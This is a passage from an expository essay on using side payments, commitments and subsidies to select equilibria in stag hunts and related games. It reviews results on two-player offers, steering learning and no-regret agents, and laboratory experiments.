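If the planner also gains *B* when both hunt stag, it maximises (*B* + 2*f*)(4 − *f*)/8, and the best fee is 2 − *B*/4. This fee is zero when *B* is 8, and for larger *B* the planner does better to pay a subsidy. So whether the planner should tax or subsidise Stag depends on how its own gain compares with the revenue, even though the hunters' problem is the same in both cases.

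Ennis and Keister also let their government employ some people directly to produce and look for trading partners. They choose parameter values for which this would be wasteful if policy did not affect which equilibrium people reached. With that effect included, the best policy has some public employment, because private producers can then count on finding some partners. The public employees serve the same purpose as the first hunter in a divide-and-conquer scheme.

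## When the payer is one of the players

A hunter with some savings could take the planner's place by promising the other hunter slightly more than 3 for hunting stag alone. Both then hunt stag and the promise costs nothing, as with Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider. Unlike the outsider, the payer also has to choose an action, so a player's promises change the player's own incentives as well as the recipient's.

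*Internal Implementation* (Anderson, Shoham and Altman, 2010) studies games in which one player publicly promises the other payments that depend on the outcome, and then both choose their actions simultaneously.

### One player makes the offers

Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 7, 7 | 0, 9 |
| **Defect** | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

Without payments, both defect and get 3. Suppose only the first player, who chooses the row, can promise payments. The first would most like to defect while the second cooperates, and the second will agree to this for slightly more than the 3 they could get by defecting too. But promising 3.1 for that outcome isn't enough. If the second cooperated, the first would then get 5.9 by defecting and 7 by cooperating, so the second couldn't count on the first to defect. The first therefore also promises to pay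 2.1 if both cooperate.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4.9, 9.1 | 0, 9 |
| **Defect** | 5.9, 3.1 | 3, 3 |

Defect is now dominant for the first player, and Cooperate is dominant for the second. The first player pays 3.1 and ends up with 5.9. It never pays the promised 2.1, which is due only if both players cooperate. Without that promise, the second player would regret cooperating if the first also cooperated, and the first would have a reason to cooperate.

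Joint cooperation would produce a total payoff of 14 instead of 9. The first player could bring it about by promising to pay the second 2.1 if both cooperate and 4.2 if only the second does, but the first would then end up with 4.9 and therefore prefers the less efficient outcome.

The same method works in any finite game. The payer can commit to an action by promising the other player a large sum for every outcome in which the payer does something else. The payer then only has to raise the other player's payoff to what their best reply would give them. Leaving out tiny sums to break ties, the payer's net payoff from an outcome is

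total payoff there − the most the other player could get against the payer's action.

This is 14 − 9 = 5 for joint cooperation, 9 − 9 = 0 if only the first player cooperates, 9 − 3 = 6 if only the second does, and 6 − 3 = 3 for joint defection. In a two-by-two game, a payer who wants a definite outcome has only these four numbers to compare. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) lets the payer commit directly to an action as well as to payments. The first player could then commit to defecting and would need only the promise of 3.1.

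How much the payer gains depends on the type of game. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, promises can't help the payer. Promises only add to the other player's payoffs, so that player can still secure at least as much as before. Payments between the two don't change the total, so the payer can't end up with more. In a common-maximum game, one outcome gives both players their highest payoff. The payer can reach it without paying anything, as in the Stag–Hare game, by promising to pay only if the other player plays their part and the payer doesn't. The promise must be large enough that the other player would play their part even then.

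The payer's promises can also make the players worse off in total. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate this with a version of Chicken:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The game has two pure equilibria, and the total payoff is higher in the one where the first driver swerves and the second goes straight. But the first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if that outcome occurs. The promise makes going straight dominant for the first driver, so the second swerves, and the total falls from 3 to 2. The first driver gets their favourite equilibrium and pays nothing. There is no limit to the possible loss. If the second driver valued going straight past a swerving opponent at 1,000 instead of 2, the same promise would reduce the total from 1,001 to 2.

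### Both players make offers

The second driver in that last case would gladly pay the first to swerve. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people with clear property rights who can bargain without cost should reach an efficient outcome. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, test this idea by letting both players simultaneously make binding offers of what they will pay each other for every pair of actions. The players then see both sets of offers and choose their actions.

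The main result for two players uses what Jackson and Wilkie call a solo payoff. This is the most a player could secure by being the only one to make offers, if the worst equilibrium for that player always followed. (The player may only be able to get arbitrarily close to it.) Write *r*ᵢ for player *i*'s solo payoff. A pure equilibrium *x* of the original game survives, with its payoffs unchanged, exactly when

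*u*₁(*x*) ≥ *r*₁ and *u*₂(*x*) ≥ *r*₂.

If the condition holds, the players can make no offers and play *x*. They can respond to any unexpected offer with the equilibrium that is worst for the player who made it, so neither gains by making one. If the condition fails for one player, that player can cancel the other's offers by promising the same sums back, and then add the offers that secure the solo payoff.

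In the Stag–Hare game, each hunter's solo payoff is 4, because either could make the promise of slightly more than 3. Stag–Stag therefore survives, but Hare–Hare doesn't, because it pays only 3. The hunters don't need a planner or a selection rule, as long as they can see that one of them would make the promise if they were otherwise going to play Hare–Hare. They do need some savings, because a single hare wouldn't be enough to pay what was promised.

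The ability to make offers can also destroy an efficient equilibrium. Jackson and Wilkie give this example:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Up–Left is an equilibrium and has the highest total payoff. But the first player can promise to pay the second 10 whenever the first plays Up or Down, which makes Middle the first player's dominant strategy. A further promise of 0.1 at Middle–Centre makes Centre the second player's best response, and the first player gets 2.9. By promising less than 0.1, the first player can get as close to 3 as they like, and the second player can do the same at Down–Right. Both solo payoffs are therefore 3. Up–Left doesn't give both players 3, so it doesn't remain an equilibrium once they can make offers. No other outcome gives both players 3 either,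 so in every equilibrium the players randomise over their offers.

### Outcomes that need payments

Joint cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma isn't an equilibrium without payments, so the condition must account for the promises that make it one. Suppose the players are to play *x* and end up with payoffs *v*₁ and *v*₂. Each player *i* must at least promise to hand over anything above *v*ᵢ in every outcome where the other player keeps to *x*. Jackson and Wilkie prove that an equilibrium with definite offers can produce this result exactly when neither player could secure more than *v*ᵢ by changing their own offers while the other's minimum promises stayed in place.

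In the dilemma with payoffs of 7, 9, 3 and 0, each player would have to promise to pay the other 2 after defecting alone to support joint cooperation. Given the second player's promise, the first can get at most 7 by committing to cooperate and at most 9 − 3 = 6 by committing to defect, since the second must be paid 3 to cooperate with a defector. Joint cooperation is therefore possible when both players can make offers. If only one could, that player would choose to defect. When both promise 3.5, cooperation is dominant for both, neither can gain by changing their offers, and nobody pays anything.

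The same method fails in another dilemma with the same ranking of outcomes. Two people can each contribute to a public good, and Jackson and Wilkie assign these payoffs:

| | Contribute | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Don't** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each player promises the other 2 for contributing, joint contribution is an equilibrium. But the first player can do better by instead promising the second slightly more than 1 for each contribution, whichever of them makes it. The first player then has a reason not to contribute, since contributing would mean paying the second player more, while the second still contributes. The first player gets almost 3 instead of 2. Each player's solo payoff is 3, but the highest total payoff is only 4, so no pair of definite offers can support the efficient outcome.

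The result therefore depends on how much each player could gain by exploiting the other. Coase's example of a steel mill that affects a laundry works as he expected, because only one side's action affects the other. Two competing firms that choose quantities do less well. If their product costs nothing to make and sells for 30 minus total output, they could share a monopoly profit of 225. But each could secure at least 180 if it alone made offers. Together these amounts exceed 225, so the firms can't support the monopoly outcome, and their customers benefit.

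### A third player changes the result

With three or more players, every pure equilibrium of the original game survives, and so does every outcome that gives all the players at least as much as some equilibrium does. They survive because players can make commitments that are expensive for others to undo. Suppose the first hunter promises to pay 20 to the second hunter and 20 to a bystander if the first hunts stag. To persuade the first hunter to hunt stag anyway, the second would have to promise the first about 40 but would receive only 20.

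The bystander only has to receive payments, so two players can create this situation by finding someone to hold a bond. Adding a bystander makes joint contribution possible in the public-good game, but it doesn't help in the Stag–Hare game, because Hare–Hare now survives too. Jackson and Wilkie also point out that the advantage of larger groups depends on players making their offers separately. If all but one could coordinate their offers, they could undo the remaining player's commitments, and the problems of the two-player case would return.

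### Restricting what the players can promise

In the public-good game, the first player undermines cooperation by paying for contributions that the first player makes. If players could reward only each other's contributions, this offer would be impossible. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, develop a general scheme of this kind. Each player promises the other a payment for keeping to an assigned strategy, and the payments have to meet two conditions:

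- The payment is at least as large as the recipient's gain from deviating.
- The payment is no larger than the most the payer could lose if the recipient deviated.

In the public-good game, a player gains 2 by not contributing, and the other loses 3. Payments of 2 each therefore meet both conditions, and the payments cancel out when both players contribute. If one player withdraws their promise to pay, the other stops contributing, and the player who withdrew it gets at most 1.

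Suitable payments exist at the outcome with the highest total payoff in every two-player game. A deviation from that outcome can't raise the total, so the other player must lose at least as much as the deviator gains. The payments don't always cancel, however. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) gives a dilemma in which the players receive 7 and 5 if both cooperate, and could gain 2 and 4 by defecting. The smallest rewards that prevent this are 2 for the first player and 4 for the second. Each player pays the other's reward, so their payoffs become 5 and 7.

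Liu and colleagues' conditions are also weaker than they look. They test whether a player would withdraw a payment and whether a player would change their action, but not whether one would do both. This matters in another of their examples:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.55 |
| **Defect** | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The second player must pay the first at least 0.4 to stop the first from defecting. The second can get at least 0.5 by promising nothing and defecting, so it won't make a net payment above 0.1. The first would therefore have to pay back at least 0.3, but it won't pay more than 0.2, the most it could lose if the second defected. So no payments of this kind support joint cooperation once players can change both their payments and their actions.

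Liu and colleagues solve this by adding a mediator who can enforce actions as well as payments. Each player accepts or refuses the whole package, so nobody can collect a payment and then deviate. In any finite game, this arrangement can support every outcome whose total payoff is at least that of the worst equilibrium, without outside money. The assumption is strong, because if a court can make the hunters hunt stag, they hardly need side payments. The result also relies on the other players imposing the harshest possible punishment on anyone who refuses, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is not a credible threat.

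### Requiring both players to agree

*Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada, 2003) shows that a less demanding solution, a simple right to refuse payments, isn't enough. In the public-good game, if the players try to support joint contribution, one of them must end up with at most 2. That player can instead refuse all payments, offer the other player 1.5 to contribute alone, and get 4 − 1.5 = 2.5.

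Players can reach an efficient outcome if each can make acceptance depend on what the other offers. Each accepts the agreed payments only if the other made the agreed offer. Otherwise, they play an equilibrium of the original game. For two players, Yamada requires the original game to have, for each player, a pure equilibrium that gives that player no more than the agreement does. A similar result holds even when players can't promise more than they earn in the game, if the contracts also make payments depend on acceptance.

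Geffner and colleagues describe a comparable rule, under which either player can cancel all the promises before play begins. They consider it unrealistic to let people cancel each other's binding contracts, so they propose making the promises gradually. In each round, the players can add only a small amount to their promises, and they continue only if everyone agrees. Their example is:

| | A | B |
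|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Without payments, the only equilibrium is A–A. The players could do better at B–B if the first player paid the second, but a first player who could make one large set of promises would commit to B and pay only 1. The second player would then end up with −2, which is worse than no deal.

Suppose nobody can promise more than 1 per round. In each of six rounds, the first player promises to pay the second player 1 if both play B, which changes the payoffs there to 4 and 3, and both then play B. If either departs from the plan, they stop and play A–A. A–A remains an equilibrium whatever is promised in a single round, because a player who deviates from it alone loses 2 and a promise of at most 1 can't offset that. The threat to play A–A is therefore credible, and neither player gains by trying to get a better deal.

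Geffner and colleagues prove that a small enough limit works for any division of the highest possible total that gives every player strictly more than some equilibrium of the original game does. That equilibrium must be robust to small changes in the payoffs, as strict equilibria are. The public-good game qualifies, since not contributing is strictly dominant and joint contribution gives each player 2 instead of 0. In the version of Chicken, the efficient equilibrium doesn't improve on the first driver's favourite for both drivers, because the first would get 1 instead of 2. The drivers could still agree on a division of 3 that gives the first more than 2 and the second more than 0.

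The hunters could also share their catch equally. Jackson and Wilkie suggest this kind of contract because it aligns the players' interests and removes the incentive to make further offers that upset the efficient outcome. If one hunter chose Stag and the other Hare, each would get 1.5, so the deviation losses would be 2.5 at Stag–Stag and 1.5 at Hare–Hare. Stag–Stag would be risk dominant without any savings or outside money, although Hare–Hare would still be an equilibrium.

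None of these agreements specifies how to divide the gains. Geffner and colleagues compare this problem to Battle of the Sexes, since everyone wants a deal but each prefers a larger share. They suggest a default, such as an equal split, for players who haven't agreed on anything else. The default can work as a focal point only if the players recognise it before they start making promises.

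## Temporary payments and players who learn

A planner who pays one pair of hunters to hunt stag may have to pay the next pair too. But if hunters learn from what others have done, a payment this season can change what hunters do in later seasons, and the planner may be able to stop paying. Whether the effect lasts depends on how the hunters learn.

### Basins of attraction

Suppose a large population of hunters repeatedly pair off at random to play the Stag–Hare game, and a share *x* of them hunt stag. Stag hunters do better on average than hare hunters when *x* is above 3/4, the same threshold as for a single hunter's confidence. If hunters gradually switch to whichever choice is doing better, Stag spreads if *x* starts above 3/4 and dies out if it starts below. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. The basin of Hare–Hare covers three-quarters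 of the possible shares, and that of Stag–Stag covers the rest.

In the most common model, the replicator dynamics, an action spreads in proportion to its payoff advantage. *Node-Wise Dynamic Optimal Control for Evolutionary Games on General Multilayer Networks* (2026) writes the rate of change of *x* in a game with two actions as

*x*(1 − *x*)(*Kx* + *L*(1 − *x*)),

where *K* is the gain from cooperating when the other player cooperates and *L* is the gain when the other defects. In the Stag–Hare game *K* is 1 and *L* is −3, so the last bracket is 4*x* − 3. In a Prisoner's Dilemma both are negative, so defection spreads from every starting point and no share of cooperators is large enough to sustain itself.

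If the two hunters in each pair come from separate populations, the boundary between the basins becomes a curve. When half of the first population hunt stag, about 92% of the second must do so for both populations to end up hunting stag.

### A subsidy that can end

A subsidy of *s* for hunting stag lowers the boundary to (3 − *s*)/4. The planner can therefore subsidise Stag until more than 3/4 of the population hunt it, and then stop. When a fraction *x* of the population hunt stag, the subsidy must exceed 3 − 4*x*, so the planner can reduce it as Stag spreads. This threshold is 2.6 when a tenth of the population hunt stag and 1 when half do.

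Suppose the planner always pays this minimum plus a margin *m*, so that

*s* = 3 − 4*x* + *m*,

and stops once *x* passes 3/4. Stag's advantage is then always *m*. The table shows the result under the replicator dynamics, starting from *x* = 0.1, if each hunter hunts once per unit of time.

| Margin | First subsidy | Time until 3/4 | Total cost per member of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 33 | 14.5 |
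| 0.5 | 3.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The smallest margin has the highest total cost because the population changes so slowly that the planner pays for much longer. Increasing the margin keeps lowering the total cost, but never below about 1.28.

This depends on hunters responding more quickly to larger gains. If each hunter instead reconsiders once per unit of time on average and picks the better action, however small its advantage, a larger margin saves no time. The falling subsidy with almost no margin then costs about 0.47 per member, while a constant subsidy of 3 costs 1.9. To keep costs down, a planner therefore needs to know how quickly hunters respond as well as what they prefer.

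The best schedule also depends on how the planner counts costs. *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* (2026) minimises the total of squared spending over time, which penalises short bursts of heavy spending. In the Stag–Hare game under the replicator dynamics, with no deadline, this objective gives a subsidy of 6 − 8*x*, twice the minimum. Both the subsidy and Stag's advantage fall to zero at *x* = 3/4, so the planner needs to add a small final payment to move play past that point.

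Stopping the payments too early wastes the money. If a hare is really worth 3.4, the boundary is 0.85, and Stag will decline again if the planner stops at 0.8. A falling subsidy also gives hunters who understand it a reason to keep hunting hare. One hunter among thousands can't affect the subsidy, but one of only two might hunt hare to keep it from falling.

### Rare mistakes and the long run

In these models, a population that passes the boundary never goes back. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, asked in 1993 what happens if people occasionally make mistakes or experiment. Enough simultaneous mistakes can move a population across the boundary, so it eventually leaves any equilibrium it reaches. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become extremely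 rare.

We can find it by counting the mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium. Suppose there are ten hunters. Each season, every hunter chooses the action that would have done better against last season's shares of stag and hare hunters, but has a 5% chance of doing the opposite by mistake. To leave Hare–Hare, at least eight must hunt stag by mistake in the same season, because seven is less than 3/4 of ten. To leave Stag–Stag, only three must hunt hare by mistake. If the chance of a mistake is a small number *e*, the first event has a probability of roughly 45*e*⁸ and the second of roughly 120*e*³. As *e* shrinks, the first becomes ever rarer relative to the second, so the hunters spend almost all their time at Hare–Hare.

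In a symmetric game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is again the one selected, because it has the larger basin of attraction and so takes more mistakes to leave. A subsidy above 1 moves the boundary between the basins below 1/2 and reverses the result, but only if the subsidy lasts.

| Lasting subsidy | Mistakes needed to leave Hare–Hare | Average wait, in seasons | Mistakes needed to leave Stag–Stag | Average wait, in seasons |
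|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 620 million | 3 | 87 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 16,000 | 6 | 360,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 87 | 8 | 620 million |

If the planner withdraws the subsidy after the hunters have moved to Stag–Stag, the first row applies again, and they stay there for 87 seasons on average. Keeping the subsidy costs more than 1 per hunter every season, while the move raises the value of each hunter's catch by only 1. A lasting promise to pay a lone stag hunter slightly more than 2 also moves the boundary below 1/2. At Stag–Stag, this promise costs only about 0.1 per hunter per season, because the planner pays only after a mistake.

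Similar results hold for some learners that don't calculate best responses. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) describes earlier work on learners that repeat actions that have given them high payoffs and sometimes act at random. In a stag hunt, two such learners may end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium even though both would do better at the other one.

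### How long is the long run?

The most practical objection to these models is that play can take a very long time to leave an equilibrium. With a hundred hunters instead of ten, leaving Stag–Stag takes 26 simultaneous mistakes, which would happen about once in 370 billion seasons. The hunters would eventually spend nearly all their time at Hare–Hare, but that is too far off to matter to a planner who has moved them to Stag–Stag.

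Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that the wait is much shorter if hunters respond only to their neighbours. Suppose the hunters live around a lake and each hunts with the two next door. A stag hunter with one hare-hunting neighbour sees half of their neighbours hunting stag, less than the 3/4 needed, and switches to Hare. A single mistake can therefore spread around the whole lake. With a lasting subsidy slightly above 1, half is enough to make Stag better, so two adjacent stag hunters can convert everyone else.

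Under this theory, the right policy therefore depends on the population. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, a temporary subsidy can have a practically permanent effect. Where hunters copy their neighbours, the effect may disappear soon after the subsidy ends, but a modest lasting incentive works quickly.

A second objection is that the counts assume a mistake is about equally likely at either equilibrium. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that if the error rates can depend on what the population is doing, the model can select either equilibrium. Suppose the ten hunters make mistakes with probability *e* at Hare–Hare but only *e*³ at Stag–Stag, perhaps because they take more care when a partner relies on them. The probability of leaving Stag–Stag is then proportional to *e*⁹, compared with *e*⁸ for leaving Hare–Hare, so Stag–Stag is stochastically stable. One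 could also argue that people avoid mistakes that lower their payoff more. A lone mistake lowers it by 3 at Hare–Hare and only 1 at Stag–Stag, so this would strengthen the prediction of Hare–Hare. A planner can't tell from the payoffs which equilibrium is stochastically stable and would have to observe how often people deviate, and when.

### An early experiment with artificial learners

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) tested whether a planner could learn to set payments for two simple learning programs, and what happened when the payments stopped. Each program had one parameter, which set its probability of cooperating, and adjusted it to raise its own payoff. The planner was a small neural network that took both actions as input and could then add or subtract up to 3 from each program's payoff.

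The planner's goal was to maximise the players' total payoff, leaving out its own payments. This is awkward to learn by ordinary trial and error, because a payment doesn't affect that total in the round in which the planner makes it. It only affects what the players learn to do next. Baumann and colleagues therefore made the planner look one learning step ahead, using the approximation

total after the step ≈ total now + the sum, over both players, of (change in the player's parameter) × (effect of that change on the total).

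The payments affect this sum by changing how each player's parameter moves. The planner adjusts them to increase the sum, so it learns to reward each player for moving in whichever direction helps the pair. A small penalty on the size of the payments discourages wasteful ones.

Baumann and colleagues tried three games. In all three, joint cooperation gave each player a payoff of 3 and joint defection gave each a payoff of 1. The players started with a 25% chance of cooperating and played 4,000 episodes, with or without the planner. The researchers then switched the planner off and ran another 4,000. The percentages are the probability that both players cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

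| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a lone defector | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Payoff to a lone cooperator | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Without the planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 episodes after switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted only in the Stag Hunt, the only one of the three games where joint cooperation is an equilibrium. In this version, a player should cooperate if the other player's probability of cooperating is above 1/2. The players started at a probability of 1/4, inside the basin of joint defection. The planner moved them past the boundary, so they kept cooperating after the payments stopped. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does, so they soon stopped cooperating. In Chicken, a player gains 0.5 by defecting against a cooperator. The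 53.8% has a standard deviation of 29 points, which suggests that many runs were still changing when the experiment ended.

Even when the planner had to keep intervening, it needed to pay less over time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it first rewarded cooperation, which was cheap because the players rarely cooperated. Once they usually cooperated, it switched to punishing defection, which had become rare.

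Restricting the planner to redistribution, so that it could only move payoff from one player to the other, had the most effect in the Stag Hunt. Joint cooperation fell to 69.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 45.3 points. Seven runs at about 99% and three near zero would give these figures. Baumann and colleagues suggest that redistribution can't make joint cooperation more attractive or joint defection less so. That is true, but the rules allowed the planner to move slightly more than 1 from a lone defector to a lone cooperator, which would make cooperation dominant. The failures therefore seem to come from the learning method rather than from redistribution itself.

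In the main results, the planner also had direct access to the players' parameters and expected payoffs. When it had to estimate the effects from play, joint cooperation fell to 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken. Cooperation stayed at 96.0% in the Stag Hunt, but the average payment per round rose from 0.45 to 4.89.

Later work reduces what the planner has to know in advance. In *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (2024), the planner first watches how the players respond to random payments, then fits a model of their learning rule and plans with it. This method moved two learners to the better equilibrium of a stag hunt, while two rival methods of fitting the model failed. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) trains a planner for a stag hunt in which two agents move around a grid. The agents learn to chase hares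 unless the planner's payments steer them towards the stag, which works even though the planner sees only their recent movements.

### Players with no regret

Results like these apply to particular kinds of learners. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, look for payments that work on a much wider class. A player's regret after *T* rounds is

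(what the best single action would have earned if played in every round) − (what the player actually earned),

given what the other player did and what the planner offered. A player has no regret if this difference, divided by *T*, shrinks to zero or below. Many standard learning algorithms guarantee it, usually with a total regret that grows no faster than √*T*.

The no-regret condition is too weak to predict which equilibrium players will reach. Two hunters who hunt hare forever have no regret, because neither would have gained by always hunting stag while the other hunted hare. But a no-regret player must eventually stop playing an action that is always worse than another by some fixed amount.

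The planner can use this by promising 4 to a lone stag hunter, as before, which makes Stag earn 1 more than Hare whatever the other hunter does. Each time a hunter chooses Hare, they fall 1 further behind what they would have earned by always choosing Stag, so the number of times they choose Hare can't exceed their total regret. The planner pays only when one hunter chooses Stag and the other Hare, so its total payments to one hunter are at most 4 times the number of times the other chooses Hare.

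Suppose each hunter's total regret after *T* rounds is at most 4√*T*. After 10,000 rounds, each has hunted hare at most 400 times, or 4% of the time, and the planner has paid each at most 0.16 per round on average. After a million rounds, the limits are 0.4% and 0.016. The planner's total spending may keep growing, but its average payment per round shrinks to zero as play approaches Stag–Stag.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove a similar result for every pure equilibrium, including those that aren't strict. They start from Monderer and Tennenholtz's free promises. These may leave a player indifferent between the target and another action, so the planner adds a small bonus *a* for playing the target. A larger bonus makes deviations rarer but costs more in every round. Ignoring constants, if the average regret is *r*, players deviate in at most a share *r*/*a* of rounds and the planner pays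 at most *a* + *r*/*a* per round. Setting *a* to √*r* balances these effects and makes both limits proportional to √*r*. If *r* falls in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, both limits fall in proportion to 1/*T*^(1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds.

### Why a fixed total budget isn't enough

Zhang, Farina and colleagues also prove that no fixed total budget can guarantee success, even though a temporary subsidy has a finite total cost. They construct players who stay at the bad equilibrium unless the planner's offer makes one of them want to leave. When it does, the players choose an outcome that costs the planner more than 1/2. A planner with a budget of *B* can afford this fewer than 2*B* times. The players may regret those rounds, but their average regret still goes to zero, and they spend the rest of the game at the bad equilibrium.

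The two results are consistent because they make different assumptions about how players learn. Baumann and colleagues' learners start from where they left off, so once the planner has moved them across the boundary, they stay there. A no-regret player may go back to Hare when the payments stop, and if both hunters do so together, neither will regret it. A planner who knows that its players adjust gradually can therefore plan to stop paying, but one who knows only that they have no regret must keep its promise of payment open indefinitely, although it will rarely have to pay.

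Steering is harder in games with several moves if the planner sees only the moves that players actually make, because it can't always reward a player for what they would have done in a situation that never arose. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show that no fixed limit on the payment per round is enough for all such games. Steering can still succeed if the limit is allowed to grow slowly with the number of rounds.

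### When the planner doesn't know the payoffs

All these promises require the planner to know roughly what the players stand to gain. A planner who doesn't know the value of a hare might try to find it by raising the subsidy until a hunter switches to Stag. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that this can fail because no-regret players respond to the whole history of payments. A hunter who has already earned far more than they would have by playing any single action every round can ignore the current offer for a long time without having any regret.

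The solution is to keep moving payments away from whatever the hunter is playing. If the hunter chooses Stag, the planner pays a little less for Stag and a little more for Hare in the next round. A no-regret hunter responds to these payments, and the average payments settle where the two actions are equally good. If the other hunter is playing Stag, the average payment for Hare settles 1 higher than the payment for Stag, so the planner learns that Stag was better by 1 before payments. The planner keeps the other hunter's action fixed by sending them a signal that names an action and paying them well to follow it. The planner then repeats the process with the other hunter playing Hare, and finds that Stag has to be paid 3 more than Hare.

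This method can reveal only the payoff differences between a player's own actions. For example, the earlier bonus for having a partner who hunts hare would not affect behaviour. The planner can therefore learn exactly how to steer the hunters to either equilibrium without learning which one they prefer. To make them better off, it needs to learn their preference some other way, such as by asking them.

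Zhang, Chen and colleagues also drop the requirement that average payments shrink to zero. Their planner has its own payoff and will pay forever if the result is worth the cost. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 7, 9, 3 and 0, each player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. A planner who earns *B* from each round of joint cooperation should pay a total of 4 per round if *B* is above 4. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that a planner who starts without knowing the players' payoffs can do almost as well, in the long run, as the best such scheme. Against some no-regret players, even a planner who knows the game can't do noticeably better. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) studies a related problem for very large populations, where the planner has to explore and steer at the same time.

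*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) is about a planner who sees only the outcome of each round, including in games with several moves. The planner narrows down each payoff difference by testing two payments at a time. Suppose the planner knows only that hunting hare pays between 0 and 4 more than hunting stag alone. The planner keeps one hunter at Hare and offers the other a payment of 1 for Stag over many rounds, and then a payment of 3.

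- At 1, the hunter nearly always hunts hare, so the difference must be above roughly 1.
- At 3, the hunter is indifferent and may do anything, so the test may be inconclusive.
- The planner next tries 1.75 and 3.25. The first is too low and the second is high enough, so the difference lies between roughly those values.

At least one test in each pair is always informative, because the true difference can't be very close to both payments.

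The planner alternates between learning, calculating a better recommendation and steering the players towards it. Over *T* rounds, the distance from the target falls roughly in proportion to 1/*T*^(1/4), and average payments in proportion to 1/*T*^(1/8). Halving the limit on average payments therefore takes about 256 times as many rounds, because the planner starts with so little information. If it plans to play for longer, it must also be able to make larger single payments.

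Yorulmaz and Başar tested the method on a stag hunt in which hunting stag together yields 1, hunting stag alone yields 0, hunting hare alone yields 0.7 and hunting hare together yields 0.6. Hare–Hare is risk dominant, because a hunter does better with Stag only if the other chooses Stag with probability above 2/3. From ten starting points, the players first learned to follow the planner's recommendations, which were close to random at the beginning, and then moved to Stag–Stag as the recommendations improved. Yorulmaz and Başar gave the planner its goal, the players' average payoff, directly because it couldn't have inferred that goal from their behaviour.

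The planner labels each test and each steering round, and the guarantee depends on the strong assumption that players keep a separate record of what they have learned under each label. A hunter who carried habits from one test into the next could mislead the planner. Yorulmaz and Başar say that future work should relax this assumption.

### Targets that need payment forever

Even when players learn, a planner has to keep paying them to sustain an outcome that isn't an equilibrium. Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) show this in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, using a game where two players decide whether to invest. Not investing pays 0, investing alone pays *z*, and if both invest, each gets *z* + *y*, where *y* depends on whether conditions are good or bad. If *z* is 1 and *y* is known to be −3, each player loses 2 when both invest,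 so both investing is not an equilibrium. A planner who wants both to invest has to pay each of them more than 2 in every round, because a no-regret player would otherwise eventually notice that not investing does better.

Their planner also knows whether conditions are good or bad and can send the players signals about them. Signals don't always make joint investment attractive, even with added payments that shrink to zero on average. But good information before the first round can give the players a better starting point, from which they reach the target faster by a constant factor. The planner still has to pay in every round after that.

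## Experiments on equilibrium selection and on payments

How much a planner has to pay depends on how people choose in games with several equilibria. Economists have studied this in laboratories, where subjects play a game for money, usually many times and without talking. Their first choices reflect what they expect strangers to do, and their later choices also reflect what they have learned about the group.

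### Stag hunts without a planner

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled data from eight experiments on two-player stag hunts. The 970 subjects played between 8 and 75 rounds and changed partners along the way.

To compare the games, Dal Bó and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that Stag–Stag is always worth 1 more to each player than Hare–Hare. The Stag–Hare game already has this property, and three of the experiments used games equivalent to it. The table shows these three experiments alongside others whose games, after rescaling, differ from it only in what a lone stag hunter gets.

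| Payoff to a lone stag hunter | Confidence needed to play Stag | Subjects | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 | Lowest and highest session in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.33 | 10 | 90% | 100% | one session only |
| 2 | 0.50 | 90 | 69% | 90% | 70%, 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 90 | 73% | 53% | 36%, 69% |
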